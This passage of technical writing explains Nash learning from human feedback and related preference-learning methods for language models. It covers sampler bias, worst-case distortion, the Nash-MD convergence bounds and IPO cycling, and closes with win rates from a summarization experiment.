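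So the definition of the best policy no longer depends on the sampler. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that some dependence remains in practice, because a preference model trained on limited data is more accurate for the kinds of pairs in that data. A preference model also has more to learn, because a thousand responses have 999 independent score differences but 499,500 pairs, so it needs to generalize well to pairs that nobody has compared. This approach removes only the bias that would remain with unlimited data, and leaves the coverage problem unchanged.

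*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a related result about how much average benefit a method can lose by learning from comparisons. Nash learning has the same worst-case guarantee however developers sample the pairs. RLHF's worst-case loss can be exponentially larger, and it has no limit when the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other. The common practice of pairing the best response in a pool with the worst creates this kind of dependence, though the result does not show that it causes such losses in practice.

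*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) notes that IPO on online data amounts to searching for the equilibrium through self-play, and the cycling example shows that such a search can fail. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, takes small steps and compares the policy with a mixture of itself and the reference model. They prove that it converges, but with a KL weight of 0.1, their bound guarantees that the policy is within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the equilibrium only after about 80,000 steps. These steps use the preference model and need no new labels.

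Small steps also help ordinary IPO. In the cycling example, setting $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta'=2$ gives the same resting point as $\alpha=0$ and $\beta'=20$, but policies near that point now return to it. Keeping the reference model close to the current policy is therefore safe in this case if each round changes the policy only a little.

In a summarization experiment, Munos and colleagues trained policies against different opponents and used PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The policy trained only against the reference model, its starting point, beat that model 94 percent of the time but beat an RLHF baseline only 15 percent of the time. Against the same baseline, the policy trained by self-play won 49 percent of the time, and the one trained against the best mixture of the two opponents won 60 percent. The team warns that this is not a fair comparison with RLHF, because the methods relied on different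 learned models. The comparison among opponents is more informative because those runs shared the same settings, and it suggests that a high win rate against the reference model poorly predicts how a policy does against stronger rivals.
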